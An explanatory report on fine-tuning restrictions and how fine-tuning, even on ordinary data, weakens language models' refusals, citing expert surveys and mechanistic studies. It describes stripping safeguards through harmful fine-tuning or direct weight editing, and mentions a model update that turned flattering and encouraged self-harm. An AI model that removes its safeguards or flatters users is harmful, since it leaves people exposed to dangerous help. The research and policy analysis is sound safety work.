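# How well fine-tuning restrictions work against different AI risks, from bias to weapons

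## What is fine-tuning, and how can it be restricted?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general chat model to their own work, and researchers use it to study models or to build new ones without paying to train them from scratch. It can also weaken a model's safeguards, deliberately or by accident. A fine-tuning restriction is any rule or technique that limits who may fine-tune a model, on what data, or with what effect. AI developers, the websites that host models, and lawmakers all impose such restrictions to guard against harms ranging from biased medical notes to biological weapons.

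### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust the weights each time it predicts the text badly. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has learned a lot about chemistry, medicine and computer code, including some things its developer would rather it didn't know, and it does not reliably refuse to share that knowledge.

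Post-training comes next and needs much less computing power. Developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce more like them (supervised fine-tuning), or they score its answers and train it towards the ones people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches models to decline harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal. Large numbers of workers teach the models when and how to decline, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Models still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain that they turn down innocent ones.

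Safety training of this sort is itself fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes the finished model adjusts the same weights in much the same way, and the customer's changes come last.

Suppose a clinic wants a chat model to turn consultations into notes in the format its doctors use. It trains the model on a few thousand past consultations, each paired with the note a doctor wrote. Nothing in those records concerns weapons or hacking, and nobody at the clinic cares what the model would say about either. Real projects are similar. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes adapting Meta's LLaMA-2-13B to clinical notes, and *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (2024) covers a model for sorting psychiatric referrals.

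### LoRA, the cheap way to do it

Both health-care projects used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The weights of a language model sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small, and the constant α scales the add-on. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank of 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4%. The clinical-notes project used the same rank and trained under 1% of its model's weights. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues (2021) reported in *LoRA* that the method trained up to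 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning and used a third of the memory.

For most purposes, LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning, even though it is cheaper. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a long series of experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded the add-on's capacity. The add-on is also a small file that is easy to copy and share. Computing costs and file size therefore do little to stop people from fine-tuning models and distributing the results.

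The clinic's add-on may weaken the model's refusals even though it leaves every original weight intact, because the model answers questions using W′, the sum of the original weights and the add-on. If the clinic deletes the add-on, it gets the original model back, including its refusals.

### Who holds the weights

What a fine-tuning restriction can do depends heavily on whose computer the model's weights are on. Bengio and colleagues describe levels of access ranging from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to models that anyone may download together with their training data and code.

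In hosted fine-tuning, the training happens on the developer's servers and the customer never holds the weights. The clinic uploads its records, the developer trains a private version of the model, and the clinic sends questions to that version over the internet. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such a service or had announced one. OpenAI has since scheduled its self-serve service to close in steps between May 2026 and January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page.

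An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download and change. Most developers of these models keep the training data and code private, and some attach restrictive licences, even though people often call the models open source. A clinic has good reason to prefer an open-weight model, because it can run the model on its own machines and never send patient records to another company. The developer then cannot see what the clinic does with the model.

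### Seven kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who controls it | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Offering no fine-tuning | The developer | Lapses: anyone can train a copy |
| Vetting customers | The developer | Lapses: a downloader is not a customer |
| Screening the training data | The developer | Lapses: the developer never sees the data |
| Testing the model afterwards | The developer | Lapses, though the developer can test before release |
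| Licence terms | The developer writes them; courts may enforce them | Still bind people who respect licences |
| Hosting-site rules | The hosting site | Still make altered copies harder to find |
| Safeguards built into the weights | The developer, during training | Travel with every copy until someone removes them |

Offering no fine-tuning is the most complete of these restrictions, as long as the model's weights stay secret. It is also the least selective, because it blocks legitimate users such as clinics as well as criminals.

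A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can check who its customers are, monitor how they use the adapted model, and cut off those who break its rules. It can also filter the uploaded examples before training on them, but examples that pass the filter can still produce an unsafe model. Stanford HAI reports that 10 to 100 examples, none of which moderation tools flagged, were enough to make a model answer a broad range of harmful requests.

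That is the reason to test the model with harmful requests after fine-tuning, before the customer can use it. Companies publish little about these checks. But in a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuning job had failed during a step named "moderation eval refusals_v3", so OpenAI was evidently testing refusals as part of the process.

Licence terms restrict fine-tuning through written rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes the usual form, a policy listing the content users may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. Lawmakers can add legal duties. Neither licence terms nor legal duties can stop a training run, but they give the developer or the state grounds to act afterwards if somebody finds out.

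Most people get open-weight models from hosting sites, and many people share altered versions there. The largest site, Hugging Face, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 that were tagged as having no safeguards. In October the site took down one with a name indicating that it was for offensive cyber use. Similar models stayed up, some from the same uploader, and the company did not answer questions about the difference. The rule is hard to apply partly because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for attacks.

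Many of these altered copies were made without fine-tuning. According to Michigan Public, the most common way to strip models on Hugging Face of their safeguards is now to edit the weights directly, with no further training. A rule that covered only fine-tuning in the strict sense would miss copies made this way.

Safeguards built into the weights are measures the developer takes during training to make the model itself safer or harder to alter. They include ordinary refusal training; pretraining data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the original training data so that the model never learns it; and experimental training methods that aim to make later tampering slow and costly.

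### What is left after release

The first four restrictions in the table work because the developer controls customers' access to the weights. Publishing the weights removes that control, along with the developer's other protections outside the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone holding the model can easily switch off the input and output filters that closed services rely on heavily.

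Developers also lose the ability to recall a model once they release its weights. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which by Casper and colleagues' count was drawing over 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can still delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers but a poor one against motivated people, who can find the file elsewhere or may have saved it already.

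Safeguards built into a model's weights remain in every published copy, but Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removing them onerous. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard in a model whose weights one holds, and current models do not seem to have much of it. Researchers tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). However, that count does not show how much effort each defeat took, which is what matters for judging tamper resistance.

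Developers cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, so a careful developer first tests how harmful the model could become. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn how dangerous an outsider could make it. OpenAI called this malicious fine-tuning. The term covers any fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards or add harmful capability, even when a developer does it as a safety test.

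Restrictions enforced on a developer's servers depend on the model's weights staying private, because a thief who copied the weights would escape every one of them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### What the restrictions protect

Fine-tuning restrictions are meant to protect at least three things, and they fail in different ways for each, but people argue about whether the restrictions work as though there were only one.

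A model's refusals are the most familiar safeguard that fine-tuning can remove. They are a layer of behaviour over what the model has already learned, and removing them exposes what is underneath. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples. Afterwards, the models answered kinds of harmful requests that the examples had not covered, including requests for malware. The training had taught the models very little. The researchers thought it had removed the guardrails and revealed behaviour learned in pretraining.

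A restriction may instead preserve a model's lack of dangerous knowledge. If the developer kept a subject out of pretraining, someone who removes the model's refusals still has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues judge from the research so far that filtering out an entire scientific field can give lasting protection, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or the habit of refusing, does not. Even for technical subjects, results depend on how the developer filters the data, and one attempt on gpt-oss achieved little. It is also unclear whether filtering can help where harmful and useful knowledge are nearly the same, as in computer security.

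Fair treatment of social groups is different again, because it rarely shows in a single answer. Imagine that the clinic's model writes "patient reports severe pain" for some patients and "patient claims severe pain" for others. Each note looks fine alone, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them. A model might have this bias even if it refuses every request about explosives and contains no knowledge of pathogens. It may have learned the pattern from the clinic's own records during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is also a standard tool for debiasing, which means changing a model so that it treats groups more fairly, and a ban would prevent that use too.

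Researchers and governments have not given the three equal attention. A 2024 report on open models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed equity and civil rights, along with national security, among the things that open weights could harm. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope and dropped bias, which the 2025 edition had covered.

### The careless and the determined

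The clinic represents careless users, who fine-tune on ordinary data and weaken the safeguards without realizing it. Stanford HAI found that even popular, harmless datasets had this effect, though less than deliberate attacks did. Careless users do not resist restrictions. If a test after training showed that its note-taking model now answered questions about explosives, the clinic would presumably want it fixed.

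A determined adversary has the intent, skill and patience to work around a safeguard. They can disguise training data, open a second account, ignore a licence, or download an open-weight model instead of using a hosted service. At best, most of the restrictions in the table delay them. Withholding the weights, or never teaching the model the dangerous material, is harder for them to overcome.

Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose but mean no harm. Michigan Public mentions uses in cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. It also quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one tool for removing refusals and objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what a model may discuss. Other people do mean harm but have little skill or patience. They don't need to fine-tune a model themselves, because they can download one that someone else has already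 modified. Hugging Face listed about 600 models with directly edited weights in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

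## What would count as a restriction working, and what do experts expect?

The same rule can catch a clinic's accident and miss a determined adversary, so the share of risky fine-tuning that a restriction stops is a poor measure of whether it works. A better one is the harm it prevents, compared with having no restriction, minus the value of the good uses it blocks:

effectiveness = (H₀ − H₁) − C

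H₀ is the expected harm without the restriction, H₁ is the expected harm with it, and C is what people lose when the restriction hinders legitimate work. Rules that criminals can easily evade do badly because H₁ stays close to H₀. A total ban on fine-tuning might prevent a lot of harm but still do badly because C is so large.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) express much the same accounting as a ratio, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is the product of two other ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from a model's misuses divided by the total value of its good uses. The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage by which an intervention reduces misuse divided by the percentage by which it reduces good use. If the harm is half the value, the Value Ratio is 0.5, and an intervention is worthwhile only if it cuts misuse by more than twice the percentage by which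 it cuts good use.

Their definition of misuse covers only intentional harm, so it would exclude the clinic that weakens its model without realizing it and a lot of biased output. The formula above also counts unintentional harm.

### What the answer depends on

How well a restriction works depends heavily on the user's intent. The clinic would fix a model that failed a developer's test, but an adversary whose model failed would learn something about the test and try again, or go elsewhere. A success rate measured on careless users therefore may not hold for adversaries, even when the rule and the model are the same.

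It also matters whether one success is enough to cause a disaster. Biased medical notes harm patients one at a time across thousands of clinics, so a rule that reaches most of the clinics prevents most of the harm. But an engineered epidemic needs only one group to succeed, so the people a rule misses matter far more than the number it stops.

How much a restriction on fine-tuning prevents also depends on what the model can already do. The restriction prevents more when the model lacks the dangerous knowledge than when it has the knowledge but refuses to help, because people may get past refusals by other means. If an unmodified model already helps with the harmful task, the restriction prevents almost nothing.

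A similar problem arises when people have substitutes. A restriction can take away from an adversary at most the uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the tools they already had. Someone who can download a comparable model with no safeguards loses very little when a company closes its fine-tuning service. But substitutes are rarely perfect. Anderljung and Hazell discuss a drug-discovery program that its makers built from public data and software, then used to predict toxins. They accept that rogue actors could build their own version, but argue that reducing the number of people able to cause harm would still be worthwhile. They also suspect that controls outside AI, such as screening orders at companies that synthesise chemicals, matter more.

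Finally, judging a restriction requires knowing how much beneficial fine-tuning it prevents. The companies that train large models cannot adapt them to every hospital, language and trade, so much of a model's value comes from other people's fine-tuning. Some of it makes models safer or fairer. Restricting access can also shut out academics who look for a model's faults, a drawback that Anderljung and Hazell single out.

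Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions on what people can do with AI often block good uses along with bad ones, because they apply long before any harm occurs, when the two still look alike. A request for persuasive emails might come from a fraudster or a marketing department. Society usually punishes fraud after it happens. They think earlier restrictions are easier to justify when later measures would fail, when the potential harm is very large, or when a restriction can be narrow enough to leave most good uses alone.

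### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 careless developers. Each is about to release a fine-tuned model that does one unit of harm by treating some people slightly unfairly. The country also has ten determined adversaries who want a fine-tuned model to help them start an epidemic, and each one who gets it has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. A new rule stops 90% of the careless developers and two of the ten adversaries.

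| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developers who go ahead | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm they do | 10,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Adversaries who go ahead | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of at least one epidemic | 89% | 83% |

The chance of an epidemic is one minus the chance that every remaining adversary fails. This is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ without the rule and 1 − 0.8⁸ with it.

The rule's supporters could truthfully say that it stops 90% of risky fine-tuning, since it stops 9,002 of 10,010 people. It removes nine-tenths of the everyday unfairness but leaves the country almost as likely to suffer an epidemic as before.

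The size of that second effect depends on the assumed 20%. If each adversary had only a 1% chance of success, the rule would cut the overall risk from 9.6% to 7.7%. That reduction of a fifth would be well worth having if an epidemic could kill a million people. But this assumes that the adversaries are equally capable. The two that the rule stops are probably the least capable, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

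The example has so far left out the benefits that a restriction can destroy. Suppose that each careless developer's model also does three units of good. If the rule forbids fine-tuning, it prevents 9,000 units of unfairness but destroys 27,000 units of benefit. Under the earlier 20% assumption, an epidemic would have to do about 300,000 units of harm before the ban was better than no rule. If the rule instead makes every developer test the model and repair it if necessary, at a loss of 0.1 units per model, it prevents the same 9,000 units of unfairness for a total loss of 1,000. Whether a restriction is worthwhile can therefore depend on what happens to the developers it catches.

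### From an emergency measure to a survey question

Nobody has measured most of these quantities in real life. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge them instead, and included fine-tuning restrictions among 27 safety measures. The paper defines these restrictions as limits on fine-tuning that keep a model's safeguards intact, and cites an earlier policy paper as the source of the idea.

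*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) discusses what an AI company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The responses it lists range from blocking particular users to switching the model off, and "Limit user ability to fine-tune" is one of the milder ones. A company could remove the fine-tuning function or withdraw only particular fine-tuned models. It could also make exceptions, such as letting outside auditors continue fine-tuning after everyone else had lost access.

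The two papers give different reasons for the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues worried that further training might give a model dangerous capabilities, while Uuk and colleagues worried that it might remove existing safeguards. A clinic's model that stops refusing requests about explosives is a failure by the second standard, even if the training added no information about explosives. A model trained on new pathogen data may become dangerous by the first standard while its refusals remain in place, and a developer that tests only refusals would miss this.

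An emergency limit can also be temporary, whereas a permanent legal restriction would be a constant burden, including on people who never cause an incident. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to write emergency measures into their contracts so that customers know they may lose a feature. They also expect companies to hesitate to use these measures, since customers come to depend on a model and can move to a competitor.

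O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal covers only models that the developer controls through an online service. For open-source models such as Llama-2, they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable".

### What 76 experts expected

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts and got answers from 76 (25%). Of these, 29 worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 8 on critical infrastructure. Most came from universities or non-profit organisations. About 8% worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited.

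The experts rated how far they agreed that each of the 27 measures would effectively reduce risk in each of four areas. They could also answer that they didn't know, or that the measure wasn't technically feasible yet. The table shows the share who agreed, somewhat or strongly, that fine-tuning restrictions would work. For comparison, it also shows the median share across all 27 measures.

| Risk area | Agreed that fine-tuning restrictions would work | Didn't know | Agreement on the median measure |
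|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 61% | 16% | 70% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 53% | 21% | 58% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 51% | 20% | 51% |
| Disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack | 46% | 20% | 67% |

These results are lukewarm compared with the 70% to 91% for the most popular measure overall, reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. When the experts each chose the ten measures that they thought would work best together, 24% included fine-tuning restrictions, below the 37% expected if they had picked at random. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the restrictions may add less once other measures are in place, though they warn that differences between the two rankings could just reflect inconsistent answers.

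The experts rated fine-tuning restrictions highest for weapons, but they rated nearly every measure higher for weapons than for bias, perhaps because they thought the danger called for trying everything. Compared with the other measures, the restrictions ranked fifth from the bottom for weapons, fourth from the bottom for critical sectors, close to the middle for democratic processes and a little below the middle for bias. This is roughly the pattern the worked example would predict, with the restrictions looking relatively better against diffuse harms than against catastrophic ones. The support is weak, though, because the highest and lowest figures for the restrictions differ by 11 people, and because all 76 experts rated all four areas, so most of the ratings on weapons came from people who specialise in something else.

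A bigger problem is that Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a measure is worth attempting, but it leaves out much of the difficulty of restricting fine-tuning. Fewer than 3% of the experts called the restrictions infeasible. The survey covered the largest general-purpose models, which at the time probably included GPT-4o, available only through OpenAI's services, and Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. It is hard to say what restricting the fine-tuning of a downloaded model well would involve. Some experts may have pictured a ban on releasing the weights, and others a licence that everybody obeyed.

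### Where the experts disagreed

In written comments, several experts thought fine-tuning restrictions would be most valuable against bias, although the panel as a whole gave them a higher score for weapons. Another expert doubted they would do much about bias that arises from benign use. One expected restrictions on biological design tools (specialised models for designing things like proteins) to do more than restrictions on general-purpose models.

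Comments were optional, so they can't be counted as votes. Uuk and colleagues condensed about 120 pages of them with some help from an AI model and checked the summaries themselves. The comments are still useful because each one depends on a claim about how the harm happens.

The experts disagree about bias. If biased models mostly result from careless fine-tuning, a rule that reaches careless people should help, and bias is the risk that restrictions are best suited to. But if the clinic's model has picked up a bias from the doctors' own notes, a check on its refusals would find nothing wrong. To catch the bias, a restriction would have to require a direct check for unequal treatment. The original model may also have been biased before anyone fine-tuned it, in which case stopping the fine-tuning would leave the bias in place. Among all the experts, 16% somewhat disagreed that the restrictions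 would work for bias, compared with 7% for weapons.

The comment about design tools concerns what a model has learned before fine-tuning. A large chatbot's training data includes a good deal of biology, but a specialised model whose developer left out dangerous data might gain the harmful ability only through further training. Restricting that training would then give more protection, but whether it does in practice depends on how easily people can get the data and the model.

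More recent expert opinion hasn't settled this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. In late 2025, their 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10% over the next five years, even with pragmatic safety measures in place. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. If the experts are even roughly right, a restriction that reduced the danger slightly could be worthwhile despite considerable drawbacks, though most of the danger would remain. But the experts rated risks, and the study doesn't assess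 fine-tuning separately. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) catalogues safety measures but doesn't assess how well they work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

### What evidence could show

The survey records what a small group of people believed in 2024 about how well restrictions would work under ideal conditions. Experiments and real cases can test several of those beliefs.

- **Bias.** If restrictions work best here, models that pass through them should treat social groups more equally than models fine-tuned freely, and the gain should outweigh any debiasing work that the restrictions block. The sceptic's view predicts that ordinary fine-tuning will produce or preserve unequal treatment even in models whose refusals survive.
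- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The panel's relatively high score makes sense only if fine-tuning gives people substantial uplift and the restriction holds when someone skilled tries to defeat it. A test that shows a model answering forbidden questions establishes neither. The answers might be wrong, or freely available elsewhere.
- **Specialised biological models.** If the lone expert was right, withholding data and blocking further training should remove more dangerous ability from a design tool than from a chatbot, and the ability should be expensive to put back.
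- **Cyberattacks.** The panel expected least from restrictions on critical sectors. Evidence that attackers switch easily to other models would bear this out. Evidence that they depend on a few hosted services, and give up when they lose access, would count against it.
- **Who holds the weights.** O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models under the developer's control. If they were right to, the same restriction should achieve much more on a hosted model than on a downloadable one, whatever the risk. The exception would be a safeguard in the weights that takes real effort to remove.

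## How does fine-tuning weaken a model's refusals?

Stanford HAI's findings about harmful and harmless training data come from experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat from its public weights. They then gave the models 330 requests that break OpenAI's or Meta's rules, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

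| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

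Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. One Alpaca question asks for the three primary colours. A user like the clinic would have no reason to expect such data to weaken a model's refusals. Refusals weakened further when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 with larger adjustments at each step or with smaller batches of examples, so careless settings can add to the damage.

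Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens refusals. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless. They tested neither explanation, and the two models they studied are now several generations old.

### Which ordinary data weaken refusals

In a much larger test, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five benign datasets, producing 138 versions. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with helpful answers, though Code-Alpaca covers only programming. The other two datasets each train a single task. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical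 exam questions.

Cao and colleagues made 120 of the versions with LoRA. They trained each model on 1,600 examples from each dataset, once for each of three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. They made the other 18 versions with full fine-tuning, training two of the models on the three instruction datasets.

They then measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. They counted a version's refusals as weakened if its harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

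The effect on refusals depended heavily on the dataset. Seven of the eight models had a conventional design, and with three seeds each they gave 21 LoRA runs per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca. GSM8K and MedQA usually changed harmful compliance by only a few points. The table gives the range across the three seeds for some of the models.

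| Model and method | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 1% | 34–59% | 34–58% | 36–43% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 1% | 74–83% | 54–84% | 77–80% | not run | not run |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24% | 64–68% | 46–52% | 77–92% | 22–25% | 23–28% |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1% | 19–29% | 29–48% | 7–12% | 24–36% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2% | 13–22% | 16–22% | 14–17% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

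Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, at least at these settings, but LoRA can't be relied on to preserve them. All 18 fully fine-tuned versions had weaker refusals. Qwen3-8B, the other model that Cao and colleagues trained both ways, reached 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning, compared with 23% to 34% after LoRA on the same datasets.

Results also varied with the random seed. Among the LoRA runs, the rate of compliance with harmful requests differed across the three seeds for a given model and dataset by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B, for example, complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of harmful requests after training on the same Code-Alpaca data. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not.

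The clinic's data might be among the safer kinds, since turning consultations into notes is a single task, but OLMo-2-13B is a reason not to rely on this. Fine-tuning on maths problems barely weakened the other models' refusals, but after the same training OLMo-2-13B answered between a quarter and a third of harmful requests. A rule that exempted maths data as harmless would have allowed all three of its versions.

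### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses less might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues used linear probes to examine the models' internal activations.

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and it updates the list at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one fact from such a list. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

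score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the model's numbers. The researchers use 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests to choose the w's and b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The probe is separate from the model and does not affect its answers.

Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A probe reused this way works only if the information it detects is still in the model in much the same form. A good score from a newly fitted probe would have shown only that the information was still somewhere in the model.

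They took readings at two points. One was the last token of the user's request. The other came slightly later, because chat software adds a few marker tokens after the request to signal that it is the model's turn. At the last of these markers, the model computes the first word of its reply. At each point, they measured how far apart the harmful and harmless requests were:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

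At the end of the request, all 138 fine-tuned versions had between 97% and 113% of the original model's separation, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, while the others kept 87%.

One test request asks how to rob a bank. The original Llama-3.1-8B refuses. After LoRA training on Alpaca, it starts writing a numbered heist plan, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K, it still refuses. Cao and colleagues scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the bank request scored 1.02 in the original model, 0.52 after Alpaca and 1.01 after GSM8K. But at the end of the request, the probe classified it as harmful in all three models.

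So the fine-tuned model still represents the request as harmful, but this seems to have less effect on how it begins its answer. This is evidence against the idea that models simply forget what they learned about harm in safety training.

Other results are consistent with this. Across all 138 versions, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to have less separation left just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Within a single model, the requests it answered had moved further towards the harmless side than the ones it refused. The internal change also came early in training. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation had fallen to a median of 50% after 200 training examples, close to its final 45%, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

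Some of this drift has nothing to do with safety. Fine-tuning trains a model to produce new answers, and the first word of each answer depends on the model's state just before it. To check this, Cao and colleagues built a probe for whether a request was long or short. Its accuracy at that position also fell, but by less, and the drop followed the loss of refusals much less closely.

The evidence has two weaknesses. A probe detects information that a model carries but may not use, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the lost refusals. The near-perfect readings at the end of the request also depend partly on their choice of test requests. With requests from other collections, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The gap between the two points remains, but the separation at the first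 is not fully intact.

### Broken routes and unlearned caution

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar but more specific mechanism. It argues that models learn about harmful material in pretraining, and that safety training mainly teaches them to route that material to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning then disrupts the routing but leaves the knowledge intact.

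Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned two models on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama still gave unsafe answers more than half the time when they trained it on the 100 examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety training. Removing from a customer's data the few unusual, conflicting examples that earlier researchers had blamed would therefore not have prevented the damage.

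Training on ten more examples of refusals repaired the damage, bringing unsafe answers back to zero. In a version of Llama with some extra safety training, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate of unsafe answers from 86% to 35%. Ten examples are hardly enough to teach a model what counts as harmful, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased that knowledge.

Guo and colleagues also tried to show cause and effect. They ran the same harmful request through the original model and the fine-tuned one, then copied the original's internal state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, at the point where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This doesn't show that the damage began in that layer, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer's state, so replacing that state was almost bound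 to replace the first word of the reply.

Their other evidence is about how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights they calculated

F = average of g gᵀ

where g lists how much a tiny change in each weight would alter the log-probability of the desired answer. The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the last layer, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals after the 100 examples, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues think this explains why refusals collapse while other abilities decline much less. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 91% to 77%. However, they measured the sensitivity after the refusals had already gone, so it may be a by-product of the loss.

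The two groups also disagree about where in the network the change happens. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers, while Cao and colleagues saw models with weakened refusals diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examine which of a model's behaviours are overridden by its training data. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If a developer trains a model to answer these harmless requests, it may learn to be less cautious in general, an effect Wang and colleagues call safety offset learning.

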